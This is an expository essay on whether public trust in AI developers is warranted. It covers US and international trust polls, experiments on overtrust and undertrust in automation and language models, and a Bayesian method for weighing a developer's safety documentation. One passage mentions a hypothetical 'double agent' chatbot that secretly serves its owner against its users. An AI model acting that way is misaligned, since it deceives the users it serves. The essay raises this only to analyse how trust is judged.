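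Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 US adults for Bentley University on 4–11 May 2026 and asked, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, that share fell from 30% to 20%, and 41% of this group now have no trust at all. But "businesses" includes banks, shops and hospitals that use AI as well as the companies that develop it, so a respondent may have been thinking of an employer's hiring software rather than a developer such as OpenAI.

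The Pew Research Center's question comes closer to measuring trust in AI developers, though it also covers businesses that only use AI. Between 17 and 23 February 2026, Pew asked 5,119 US adults how much confidence they had in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly" (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). Two per cent had a great deal, 6% quite a bit, 25% some, 38% not too much and 21% none, while 6% were not sure. The total with little or no confidence, 59%, was the same as in August 2024.

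In daily surveys, the polling company Morning Consult asks people whether they trust named brands, including AI developers, "to do the right thing", which is much less specific than asking whether they trust a developer to keep a definite commitment. In March and April 2026, 32% of US adults trusted OpenAI a lot or some, 23% trusted it not much or not at all, and 44% had no opinion (Laughlin, 2026, *The AI Trust Report*). For Anthropic, the shares were 17%, 9% and 73%.

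| Source | Whom people judged | On what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Nov–Dec 2025 | AI companies | Deciding how to develop and use AI | 15% trust them |
| Gottfried and colleagues, Feb 2026 | US companies | Developing and using AI responsibly | 59% have little or no confidence |
| Gottfried and colleagues, Feb 2026 | Chatbots (2,502 non-users only) | Giving accurate information | 45% call distrust a major reason for not using them |
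| Laughlin, Mar–Apr 2026 | OpenAI | Doing the right thing | 32% trust, 23% distrust |
| Gallup, May 2026 | Businesses | Using AI responsibly | 27% trust them a lot or some |

### Why the percentages are not comparable

A journalist could truthfully report from Pew's answers that 8% of Americans are confident in US companies, that 33% have at least some confidence, or that 59% have little or none. Gallup counts "some" as trust, so its 27% is most comparable to Pew's 33%. Pollsters' own headings also depend on how they group answers. Laughlin's heading "Nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI" combines the 36% who do not trust it at all with the 27% who trust it "a little".

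Survey results also depend on which answers people can choose from. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of attitudes to AI in general and found that many people choose a middle answer when one is offered, as 37% did in one recent Pew survey. All five surveys still found more negative views than positive ones, so American opinion seems to lean negative, though it is uncertain by how much.

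Only 6% of Pew's respondents were unsure about "U.S. companies", but 44% of Morning Consult's respondents had no opinion of OpenAI and 80% had no opinion of xAI. Many people apparently have a view of the industry but not of particular companies in it. An industry-wide poll is therefore weak evidence of whether the public trusts a particular developer too much or too little.

Low trust can also be mistaken for distrust. Bentley University reports that 79% of Americans aged 18 to 29 don't trust businesses to use AI. Since 20% do, almost nobody is left as undecided, so the 79% must include some people who don't know. In a Morning Consult survey of 1,048 adults on 6 May, only 12% agreed that the leaders of AI companies are generally credible and trustworthy, but only 28% agreed that untrustworthy people run these companies. At least 60% agreed with neither statement.

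Even the ranking of institutions can reverse between surveys. In Anthropic's survey, AI companies came last, below the federal government. Morning Consult asked in May who could be trusted to use AI responsibly and subtracted the share saying "cannot" from the share saying "can". AI companies scored −14 and the federal government −28. Perhaps people would rather have the government make the rules and companies operate the AI. The polls were also five months apart and calculated their scores differently, so this explanation is only a guess.

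Trust in a product can also differ from trust in its maker. On the same kind of net score, ChatGPT scored +18 in the United States this spring, while its maker, OpenAI, scored about +9. Some of the gap may come from people who know the chatbot but not the company, because "no opinion" answers pull a net score towards zero. Using ChatGPT's score to measure trust in OpenAI would have given a figure about twice as high as OpenAI's own score.

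A large sample isn't necessarily representative. Anthropic's survey has a margin of error of only 0.6 percentage points, but its panel covers internet users, so adding more of them would still leave out people who are offline. Pew recruits its panel at random, but so many people decline at some stage that its cumulative response rate is 3%. Both weight their samples to resemble the population, which corrects for differences in age or education but not necessarily for how suspicious people are of companies and surveys.

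The safest comparison is between answers to the same question at different times. Gallup's figure fell by four points this year but is still above its levels in 2023 and 2024. Morning Consult's average net score for ten AI brands rose to about 12 in October 2025, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Pew's figure was 59% in both August 2024 and February 2026, but Pew asked only those two times and could have missed a rise and fall in between. American trust most likely improved somewhat until 2025 and has since lost part of that gain.

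### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually wary. Morning Consult's net trust scores for ChatGPT in 28 countries range from 80 in Nigeria to 3 in Canada, with India at 73, Brazil at 56, Germany at 22 and Britain at 11. In the year to April 2026, the score rose in 12 of the 15 countries for which Laughlin gives a trend, but not in the United States, Canada or Australia.

These scores are for a product. The polling company Ipsos asked about something closer to a commitment when it surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 48% agreed that they trust companies that use AI to protect their personal data. This question again covers all companies that use AI, not just developers, but a company can be caught failing to protect data.

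The University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG asked 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work. Fifty-eight per cent of employees used it at least semi-regularly and 53% trusted it for work. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% used it regularly, and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it and between 40% and 48% trusted it. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* describes the same divide between emerging and advanced economies.

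Some of this divide may come from the samples. The survey was online, and Stanford HAI points out that the Nigerian respondents were more urban and better educated than Nigerians in general, though the differences between countries remained after an adjustment for age and education. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, so a score of 80 in Nigeria does not necessarily mean four times as much trust as a score of 20 in France.

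### Whether using a product shows trust in its maker

ChatGPT alone has a billion monthly users, according to a figure from the market research firm Sensor Tower reported in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*. These users live all over the world, while the evidence of distrust is mostly American, so we can't conclude that a billion people use products from companies they distrust. A typical user in India or Brazil may well trust ChatGPT.

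In the United States, 49% of adults use chatbots and 59% have little or no confidence in US companies. Those figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of adults must be in both groups, and as many as 49% could be. The overlap is clearer among young adults. In Pew's survey, roughly six in ten or more adults under 30 use chatbots, and in Gallup's, about eight in ten don't trust businesses to use AI responsibly. If both are right, nearly four in ten young adults, at minimum, use chatbots without trusting businesses with AI.

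*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews psychological research as it bears on AI systems, but its main distinctions apply to companies too. It separates perceived trustworthiness, a person's assessment of another party's qualities, from trust and from trusting behaviour, which is behaviour that reflects trust. YouGov's question *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026) concerns perceived trustworthiness, whereas Gallup's concerns trust. A count of users shows only reliance, which may not reflect trust.

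Psychologists usually assume that each of these leads to the next, but Everett and colleagues found that stated trust and behaviour don't always match. Some people say they trust an AI system but never use it. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements about as much after advice from either. The review therefore advises policymakers not to treat use as evidence of public trust.

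In Anthropic's survey, the approximately 6% of Americans who use AI every day both at work and at home trusted AI companies more than the public did. This gives some support to the idea that people use chatbots mainly because they trust the developers. But these users also trusted every other institution in the survey more, including governments, so they may just be more trusting in general. They tend to be young, urban early adopters, and they were about as likely as everyone else to want government involvement in AI (74% against 71%).

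Trust in developers also does not explain the growth in chatbot use. In Pew's surveys, the share of American adults using chatbots rose from 33% in August 2024 to 49% in February 2026, while confidence in companies did not change. Pew had changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one, but if this had any effect, it should have lowered the later figure.

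Convenience fits the American figures better. The most common uses are searching for information (42% of adults) and doing tasks at work (38% of employed adults), while only 10% of adults use chatbots for emotional support. Someone looking for a synonym has little reason to consider whether the developer is trustworthy. But 20% of adults get medical advice from chatbots, which is harder to explain by convenience alone. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) likewise describes people who dislike AI companies but regularly ask AI about their health and budgets. They may trust the answers but not the company that stores their questions, or they may be unable to afford a doctor.

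Some people also use AI because they have little choice. Sixty per cent of American adults read the AI summaries that search engines display at the top of results whether or not users want them, and another 10% aren't sure whether they read them. Some people who use chatbots at work presumably use whichever one their employer bought. Like Baier's customers with only one shop nearby, they may be relying on a company they would rather avoid.

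Not using a chatbot is also weak evidence of distrust. Sixty per cent of non-users told Pew that lack of interest was a major reason, ahead of concern about their personal information (54%) and distrust of the chatbots' accuracy (45%). Concern about personal information relates most directly to developers' conduct, so it is the most useful of these figures for tracking whether developers are losing customers to distrust.

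When people write about generative AI without being surveyed, they mostly discuss the product. Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues (2025), in *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust*, classified 230,576 Reddit posts about generative AI from late 2022 to mid-2025. Trust modestly outweighed distrust, and the most common reason for either was personal experience. In one post classified as distrust, a user complained that GPT-4 had stopped following simple instructions. The balance of trust is uncertain because Reddit's AI forums attract enthusiasts and the people labelling the sample agreed only moderately with each other. Still, the study suggests that people who use a chatbot mainly learn how well it works, and they could use it for years without learning how its developer tests new models.

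To distinguish trust from convenience or lack of choice, a pollster would have to ask the same people whether they use a product, whether they trust its developer to keep a particular commitment, whether they could easily stop using it, and what they refuse to type into it. Someone who uses a chatbot every day but never tells it their medical history distinguishes between trusting its answers and trusting its developer with their data.

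### What a poll cannot settle

A poll cannot show whether the public's level of trust is warranted. Until someone has examined the companies, there is no reason to think that the 59% of respondents who lack confidence in them are too many or too few.

The percentage of people who trust AI developers is also different from how confident people are in them. If 27% of Americans trust businesses with AI, that doesn't mean Americans give businesses a 27% chance of behaving responsibly. Most could think the chance is just under half, or close to zero. The matching test requires a measure of confidence, so a useful survey question would be "How likely is it that OpenAI will test its next model for dangerous abilities before releasing it?"

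Polls also can't show what caused the trust. Laughlin notes that the decline since October 2025 coincided with news of AI-related layoffs, deepfakes, and chatbot users' mental-health crises, but the tracking data can show only that they happened at the same time. Gemini's net trust rose by six points over the year while xAI's fell by 5.5. Google may have behaved better, built a better product, advertised more, or benefited from a famous name.

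Party identity may also influence people's answers. In 2024, Pew found no meaningful difference between Democrats and Republicans in confidence in AI companies, but by February 2026, 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans had little or no confidence. Both groups were judging the same companies over the same 18 months, though they may have heard about different conduct or objected to different things.

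### Checking a trust poll before using it

- Who paid for the poll, and what do they sell? Anthropic sells AI models, and its announcement goes on to promote its own policy proposals, though 15% is hardly a flattering figure for its industry. Morning Consult sells brand tracking, so it has something to gain if companies worry about distrust. The Pew Charitable Trusts, Pew's main funder, sell neither.
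- What was the exact wording? Anthropic's announcement paraphrases its question on trust, so a reader can't tell whether a small change of phrase would have moved the figure.
- Did the question name a developer, or did it ask about "AI", "tech" or "businesses"?
- What were people trusting the company to do, and could anyone check whether it had done it?
- Could respondents say that they didn't know? If so, how many did, and which answers did the pollster add together to get the headline?
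- Who could take part? Gallup recruits its panel from random phone numbers and addresses, as Bentley University explains, so people can't volunteer. Some surveys also mix audiences: Just Capital (2026) polled investors and executives as well as 1,000 members of the public.
- When did the interviews take place? Pew published its February answers in June, and Anthropic published answers that were six months old or more.
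- Has the pollster asked the same question before? If two polls each have a margin of error of two points, the margin on the difference between them is nearly three, so a change of one or two points may be nothing at all.

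## What studies of machines show about too much and too little trust

Researchers can set an autopilot or a chatbot to fail a fixed share of the time, so they know how much trust it deserves and can test whether people notice when it becomes less reliable. Engineers and psychologists have run such experiments since the early 1990s, while pollsters have no way to vary a company's trustworthiness. Most of the experiments measure trust in machines and not in the companies that build them, so their results don't apply directly to AI developers.

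### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) defined misuse as relying on automation too much, and disuse as neglecting it or using it too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of decades of research, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

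Both terms describe reliance, so they don't correspond exactly to overtrust and undertrust. An operator may trust a controller and still leave it off because there is no time to set it up.

Parasuraman and Riley blame much disuse on false alarms, which designers often cause by ignoring how rare the danger is. Suppose a fire alarm detects 99% of engine fires and sounds by mistake on only 1% of safe flights. If one flight in a thousand has a fire, then in 100,000 flights the alarm will sound for 99 fires and on 999 safe flights. Pilots who find that ten alarms in eleven are false will start to ignore the alarm, even though it is very accurate by most measures.

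They also used the word "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate part of a job without considering how well people can do the rest. If an office gives one clerk 500 chatbot summaries a day to check, the clerk will miss errors whether or not he trusts the chatbot. Some misuse is therefore the employer's fault and is weak evidence of how much the clerk trusts the chatbot.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

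Lee and See use three terms for how well trust fits a machine's abilities. Calibration, which the matching test measures, is the match between trust and ability. Resolution is how much trust changes when ability changes. Specificity is how closely trust follows a particular function of the machine, or its ability at a particular time. They call trust that falls short of ability "distrust", but "undertrust" is clearer, since people can trust a machine too little without expecting it to fail.

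Suppose an office chatbot answers 50% of tax questions correctly, and the staff expect it to get 60% right. An update raises its accuracy to 95%, but after months of use the staff expect only 65%. They started out overtrusting it by 10 percentage points and ended up undertrusting it by 30. Their trust also had poor resolution, because it rose by only one point for every nine points of improvement.

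If accuracy and trust had both risen steadily, they would have met at about 61%. A researcher who surveyed the staff then would have found perfect calibration, even though the staff had barely noticed the chatbot improving, because a single measurement can't reveal poor resolution. Trust can also have good resolution and poor calibration. If it had risen from 30% to 75%, it would have tracked every improvement but stayed 20 points too low.

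This calculation is valid only because the staff estimated the chatbot's accuracy. If they had instead rated their trust on a scale from "no trust" to "complete trust", a score of 60 would not mean they expected 60% of its answers to be right.

Jacovi and colleagues' experiment measures something close to resolution. Specificity concerns whether people trust the right thing, which neither the matching test nor the causal test measures. A user who accepts a chatbot's translations but checks its arithmetic has trust with high functional specificity. Someone who checks more carefully for a week after each update has trust with high temporal specificity.

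### What people base their trust on

Lee and See describe three bases of trust in a machine: performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the task) and purpose (why its designers built it). A hospital might trust a program that reads chest scans because the program has found most tumours so far, because staff understand how it identifies them, or because its designers made it for patients like the hospital's.

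For a developer's commitment to test its models, performance would be the developer's record of running the tests, process would include who can stop a release, and purpose would be what its managers are trying to achieve. Chatbot users learn a lot about the chatbot's performance. They learn something about the developer's purpose, mostly from the developer, and almost nothing about the developer's process.

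People base their initial trust on whatever information they have. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, operators who had read a description of a machine's purpose trusted it on that basis before they had seen much of its performance. People also respond to things with no obvious connection to ability. In an online survey of over 1,400 people, a website's credibility depended heavily on how fast it responded, whether it listed a physical address, and whether it showed photographs of the organisation.

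Trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. Trust based on understanding someone's motives tends to survive a failure better than trust based only on reliable performance, but the evidence about motives comes from relationships between people. Lee and See warn that machines have no intentions of their own, although they reflect their designers' intentions.

### A robot, an automated lookout and a forecasting model

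Some of the best-known experiments produced overtrust and others undertrust. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016), Georgia Tech's account of its own researchers' work, describes an experiment by Paul Robinette and colleagues. They asked 42 volunteers, mostly students, to follow an "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. Some volunteers saw the robot enter the wrong room and circle twice before finding the right one. Others saw it stop, and an experimenter told them it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building and away from the marked doorway they had used to enter.

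All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had watched it navigate badly a few minutes earlier. Their behaviour gave no sign that their trust depended on how well the robot had performed. In smaller follow-up tests, people questioned the robot's directions only when it made obvious errors during the emergency, and some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Some volunteers may also have guessed that a university would not endanger them, which would make their behaviour weaker evidence of trust. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

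In an earlier study with 319 participants and a simulated office evacuation, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) tested how a robot could win back trust after a mistake. An apology, a promise to do better, or an extra reason to trust the robot could each work if it came when the robot next asked for trust, but not immediately after the mistake. The timing of the message changed people's trust even though the robot's ability to navigate stayed the same.

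Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, found that people could trust an automated aid too little after seeing it fail. In three studies, students looked at slides of terrain and said whether they could see a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Telling them why the aid might err prevented this, but it also increased their trust and reliance "even when the trust was unwarranted," so it could lead them to rely too much on unreliable aids.

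*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people would abandon a statistical model after seeing it err, even if it was better than the alternative. Its five studies had 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students had done relative to their classmates, using information from the students' applications. Some participants saw how 15 of the model's forecasts turned out, some saw how 15 of their own did, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a cash bonus.

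The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's in forecasting students' success, and 90–97% larger in a task about airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of results, 610 (83%) saw the model do better, but this group was among the least likely to choose it. Participants who had seen the model's results were also less likely to choose it when the alternative was another person's forecasts.

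In the first study, people who had not seen the model's results rated their confidence in it at 3.04 or 3.17 out of 5 on average, depending on the group. Those who had seen the results rated it at 2.49 or 2.63. Some of this drop was probably sensible, since the model missed by more than 20 percentile points on average and people may have expected better. But they were wrong to prefer the human forecaster, who was less accurate. Seeing their own larger errors didn't significantly lower their confidence in themselves, and most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human.

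Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports a later explanation by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti: people will risk some very bad forecasts for a better chance of an excellent one. This may explain some cases of algorithm aversion, but it doesn't make choosing one's own forecasts over the model's a good choice in the first study. Participants earned a dollar for each forecast that came close to the truth, and they would have earned an average of $1.78 using the model's forecasts, compared with $1.38 using their own.

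Different conditions may explain why people followed a faulty robot but abandoned a useful model. The forecasters saw a score after each attempt, had an alternative they believed in, and were in no hurry. The people in the smoke had seen the robot fail at most once, in a calmer setting, and had to act quickly. No single experiment varied all of these conditions, so we can't tell which mattered most.

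### How people rely on language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, answer fluently on almost any subject, even when they are wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments on how people respond to models of different quality. Participants adjusted to how helpful a model was, but their trust was high from the start. In one experiment they relied on the models 83% of the time from the first trial. When they were unsure of their own answers, even a consistently unhelpful model persuaded them 61% of the time.

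Participants in these experiments adjusted their reliance less when the adviser was a person than when it was a model. They relied on helpful human advisers about as much as on those whose help was mixed. Dietvorst and colleagues likewise found that seeing errors lowered people's confidence in a model more consistently than their confidence in a human.

An experiment with AI advice that was right 75% of the time found both misuse and disuse. According to figures in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. They were only slightly able to tell right advice from wrong, and they would have been right more often if they had followed all of the advice. Richer displays made people follow more of both the right and the wrong advice without helping them tell the difference.

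*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy on average. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people tend to take that confidence seriously anyway. In experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, summarised in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling which were correct.

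Users' confidence in a language model therefore tracks its accuracy only loosely, and can be too low as well as too high. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* also describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted.

Users can also fail to adjust their trust when a system's quality changes during use. *CRiDiT*, the testbed that compares users' trust with a system's trustworthiness, follows one participant without legal expertise through a legal task. The system's score fell from 0.925 to about 0.73, but the participant's trust stayed at about 0.66, then jumped to 0.876 although the system had not improved. The two scores are not directly comparable, but trust should at least have moved in the same direction as the system's performance. The paper reports that trust mostly did not respond when performance declined.

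How people use a chatbot can show whether they are checking it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) logged 77 people as they took quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a model that the researchers had supplied with plausible misinformation. According to the summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people who relied heavily on the model often pasted in whole paragraphs and skipped the step of understanding the task. Some hesitated over a false statement but accepted it anyway.

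### What corrects trust

People correct their trust best when they find out often, quickly and clearly whether what they relied on has worked. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* provides the most direct evidence with language models. Among participants who were already very confident in their own answers, reliance fell to 21%, not significantly above chance, when feedback showed that the model was consistently unhelpful. In final trials without feedback, models changed the minds of confident participants 44% of the time and of unsure participants 89% of the time. Feedback seems to work best for people who already know something about the subject, though they may need it least.

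Older research on automation helps explain why frequency and speed matter. Lee and See write that people must usually rely on a machine to learn how good it is. People who distrust it and switch it off may never see it improve, while those who trust it a lot monitor it less, miss occasional faults and trust it still more. Early experience matters because it can start either pattern.

Trust also takes time to adjust. A fault affects trust most strongly at first, with a smaller effect over time. Trust recovers after a temporary fault, but if the fault is permanent, trust keeps falling until people understand the fault and learn to work around it. A small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one, because people can allow for an error that is always the same.

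Feedback helps only if people have enough attention to notice it. Operators whose only task was to monitor a machine caught almost all its failures, but operators with several other tasks, including experienced pilots, missed many. In a flight simulation, people were substantially better at detecting later failures after taking over a monitoring task by hand for 10 minutes.

Feedback can also lower trust too much. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants results promptly and visibly, and gave some groups a direct comparison with the alternative, yet many participants still chose the worse forecaster. Designers of feedback therefore have to check how people respond to it. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust."

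We don't know how well these findings hold outside the laboratory. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, reviewed 96 papers on adjusting trust to a machine's abilities and found 40 online studies, 61 laboratory studies and no field studies. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) points out that most studies of trust in language models also use set tasks or controlled settings. We know much less about how people trust a chatbot they have used every day for a year.

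### From machines to companies

Experiments support only part of the argument that people overtrust AI developers because they see good answers and never see bad decisions.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| People trust a machine less after they see it fail. | Experiments, though not in every situation |
| Without feedback, people often accept a language model's advice. | Experiments |
| Chatbot users see many answers but few of the developer's internal decisions. | Ordinary observation |
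| The public's trust in a developer's safety testing will therefore respond slowly when testing gets worse. | Inference |
| A good product raises trust in its developer's care for safety. | Inference |
| Regular news about a developer's internal decisions would make trust in it more accurate. | Inference |

Chatbot users get feedback mainly on mistakes they can recognise. If a recipe fails or a program crashes, they find out the same day, but they may never find out that a medical answer was wrong. They get even less feedback on a developer's internal decisions, which may leave no trace in the product.

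Severe failures are also too rare for people to learn much from them. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of a serious failure with each new model, and a careless developer has a 5% chance. After ten releases, the careful developer has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the careless one about 60%, so people may well have seen nothing go wrong at either company. The same fivefold difference is easy to see with ordinary errors, because a user who checks 100 answers from each of two chatbots would find about five errors in one and 25 in the other. These figures are hypothetical, and real rates of rare disasters are very hard to estimate, but the difficulty applies to any rare event.

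If trust in companies works like trust in machines, a long period without incidents could make the public less watchful. Fewer people would read the reports or ask about testing, and a gradual decline would be easier to miss. Lee and See's evidence for this loop comes from people operating machines, so it is only a reason to suspect that the public behaves the same way.

It is unclear whether a good product makes people trust its developer's safety work. In experiments with factory controls, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar but independent controllers, which suggests that people can judge related systems separately. But those operators could watch each controller, whereas a chatbot user sees one brand name and can't observe the safety team. Some trust in the safety work would be reasonable, since a company that builds an excellent model probably employs competent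 engineers, but their competence doesn't show that its managers would delay a profitable launch.

An experiment could test this. Researchers could give people a chatbot from an invented developer, accurate for one group and inaccurate for another, and tell both groups the same thing about the company. They would then ask how likely the company was to finish its safety tests before releasing its next model. If the group with the accurate chatbot gave much higher estimates, trust in the product would be increasing trust in the company. The researchers could repeat the experiment after telling everybody that the company had skipped a test, to see whether a good product reduced the effect of the bad news.

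Companies are also harder to judge than machines. Lee and See note that people may behave well because they want somebody's trust, whereas a machine is unaware of what its operator thinks. A developer's managers know that regulators, customers and journalists are watching, and can take the most care where those outsiders are looking. Good conduct in public view may therefore be weak evidence of how the company behaves elsewhere.

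It is also uncertain whether people judge a company more as they would a machine or a person. If they see a developer as they would a human adviser, they may adjust to its record more slowly than they would to a chatbot's. Hawley's suggestion of treating an organisation's statements like instrument readings might then help in practice, because it would encourage people to keep count of the errors.

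Finally, people who stop trusting a machine can often switch it off, but someone who stops using a developer's chatbot is still exposed to the risks from the developer's models. They also lose what little information the product provided and have to learn about the developer from other sources.

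## Weighing evidence that a developer is trustworthy

Using a chatbot teaches people little about how its developer makes decisions, so anyone judging the developer has to rely on documents, news reports and other people's inspections. The developer writes many of the documents itself and chooses what goes into them. They have some value as evidence, but a careless company can produce some of them as easily as a careful one, so an investigator has to decide how much weight to give each one.

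### What a developer has to show

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, argue that developers need competence and alignment to deserve their users' trust. Competence is the skill to build an assistant that does what it should, and alignment means that the developer's interests and values fit those of its users. A developer that built Schneier's double agent, a chatbot that secretly works for its owner, could be highly competent but would not be aligned with its users. All six authors worked at Google, so they were describing how people should judge companies like their own employer. Their account also covers only users, and for the wider public an investigator has to ask about the interests of everyone the company could harm.

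The paper discusses evidence at three levels: the design of the product, the developer's organisational practices, and governance by third parties. Evidence about design, such as test results and studies of how people use an assistant, can show that the developer's engineers are competent. But large models sometimes gain abilities that nobody predicted, and developers can't foresee every use people will find for them. Good test results are also weak evidence about the managers.

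Organisational practices include published principles, internal review bodies, and testing teams independent of the people building the model. These show that a company has the means to keep a commitment, though it may not use them when that would cost money. Manzini and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal and the tobacco companies that misled customers about smoking. They also note that signing up to a commitment can improve a company's reputation immediately, while breaking it often has few consequences.

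Third-party governance, which includes laws, regulators, standards and outside auditors, can provide a check by people who don't profit from a model's launch, but only on matters the rules cover. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), an executive order of 2 June 2026 asked AI companies to submit models for safety testing for 30 days before general release. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects bad results can decline.

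Manzini and colleagues regard documentation as a signal of trustworthiness rather than full proof, even when there is evidence from all three levels. Signals vary widely in strength, and probability theory provides a way to compare them.

### How far one piece of evidence should move the verdict

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

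*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the chance that a developer is trustworthy divided by the chance that it isn't, before considering the new evidence. The posterior odds are the same ratio after considering it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the developer is trustworthy divided by its probability if the developer isn't. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the developer.

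Suppose a developer has promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, and an investigator who has no idea whether it will keep the promise starts with a 50% probability that it is trustworthy. Suppose also that 90% of trustworthy developers publish a safety policy, and 80% of untrustworthy ones do too. If this developer publishes one, the odds that it is trustworthy become 90 to 80, or about 53%. If it doesn't, the odds become 10 to 20, or about 33%. Publishing a policy raises the probability much less than not publishing lowers it, because almost all developers publish one.

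Suppose that 80% of trustworthy developers and 20% of untrustworthy ones would pass a thorough audit, so passing has a likelihood ratio of 4. If the developer publishes a policy and passes the audit, the odds that it is trustworthy are 1.125 × 4, or 4.5 to 1, which is a probability of about 82%. Passing the audit without the evidence from the policy would give a probability of 80%. If the developer publishes the policy but fails the audit, the probability is about 22%.

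These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. The next table varies the starting probability and adds a lenient audit, which 80% of trustworthy developers and 60% of untrustworthy ones would pass.

| Starting probability | No policy | Policy | Policy, passes searching audit | Policy, passes lenient audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 22% | 53% | 27% |
| 50% | 33% | 53% | 82% | 60% |
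| 80% | 67% | 82% | 95% | 86% |

A sceptic who starts with a 20% estimate that the developer is trustworthy, then learns that it has passed a thorough audit, ends up at 53%. A neutral person reaches 53% after seeing only the policy. Both have reasoned correctly from different starting points. People who disagree about a developer after reading the same audit should check whether they disagree about the audit or already had different opinions of the company.

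A reasonable basis for the starting probability is how often similar companies have kept similar promises, adjusted for how much this company would gain by breaking its own. An opinion poll is a bad basis, because the question is whether the public's trust is warranted.

The calculation also sorts developers into only two groups, so it doesn't separate competence from alignment. A developer might fail to test properly because its staff don't know how, or because its managers would rather launch on time. A brilliant technical paper on safety testing makes incompetence much less likely, but it is weak evidence about the managers' priorities. It helps to ask which kind of failure each piece of evidence would rule out.

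### When two pieces of evidence are really one

We can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that if we already knew whether the developer was trustworthy, one piece wouldn't help us predict another. Suppose a developer passes the searching audit, and two newspapers and the company's blog report it. Someone who treats the three reports as three audits will multiply 4 × 4 × 4, get odds of 64 to 1, and conclude that the developer is more than 98% likely to be trustworthy. Because there was only one audit, the probability is still 80%.

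Partial overlap between sources is harder to spot. A second auditor may draw her own conclusions but use test logs that the developer selected for the first. Her report adds some evidence, since she might have caught a mistake in the analysis, but she would miss anything the developer left out of the logs. The likelihood ratio for her report is therefore between 1 and 4. Similarly, five former employees who describe the same meeting are better evidence than one, but if all five heard about it from a colleague, their accounts together are roughly as good as that colleague's alone. Evaluators can account for this overlap by tracing each item back to whoever first observed the conduct, and counting observers instead of documents.

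### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if making it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when such statements deserve belief. In one example, Sally applies to Rayco, which has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and only she knows how able she is. If she would be bored in the undemanding job with high ability and overwhelmed in the demanding one with low ability, she has no reason to lie, so Rayco can ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim to be able, and Rayco will learn nothing from her claim.

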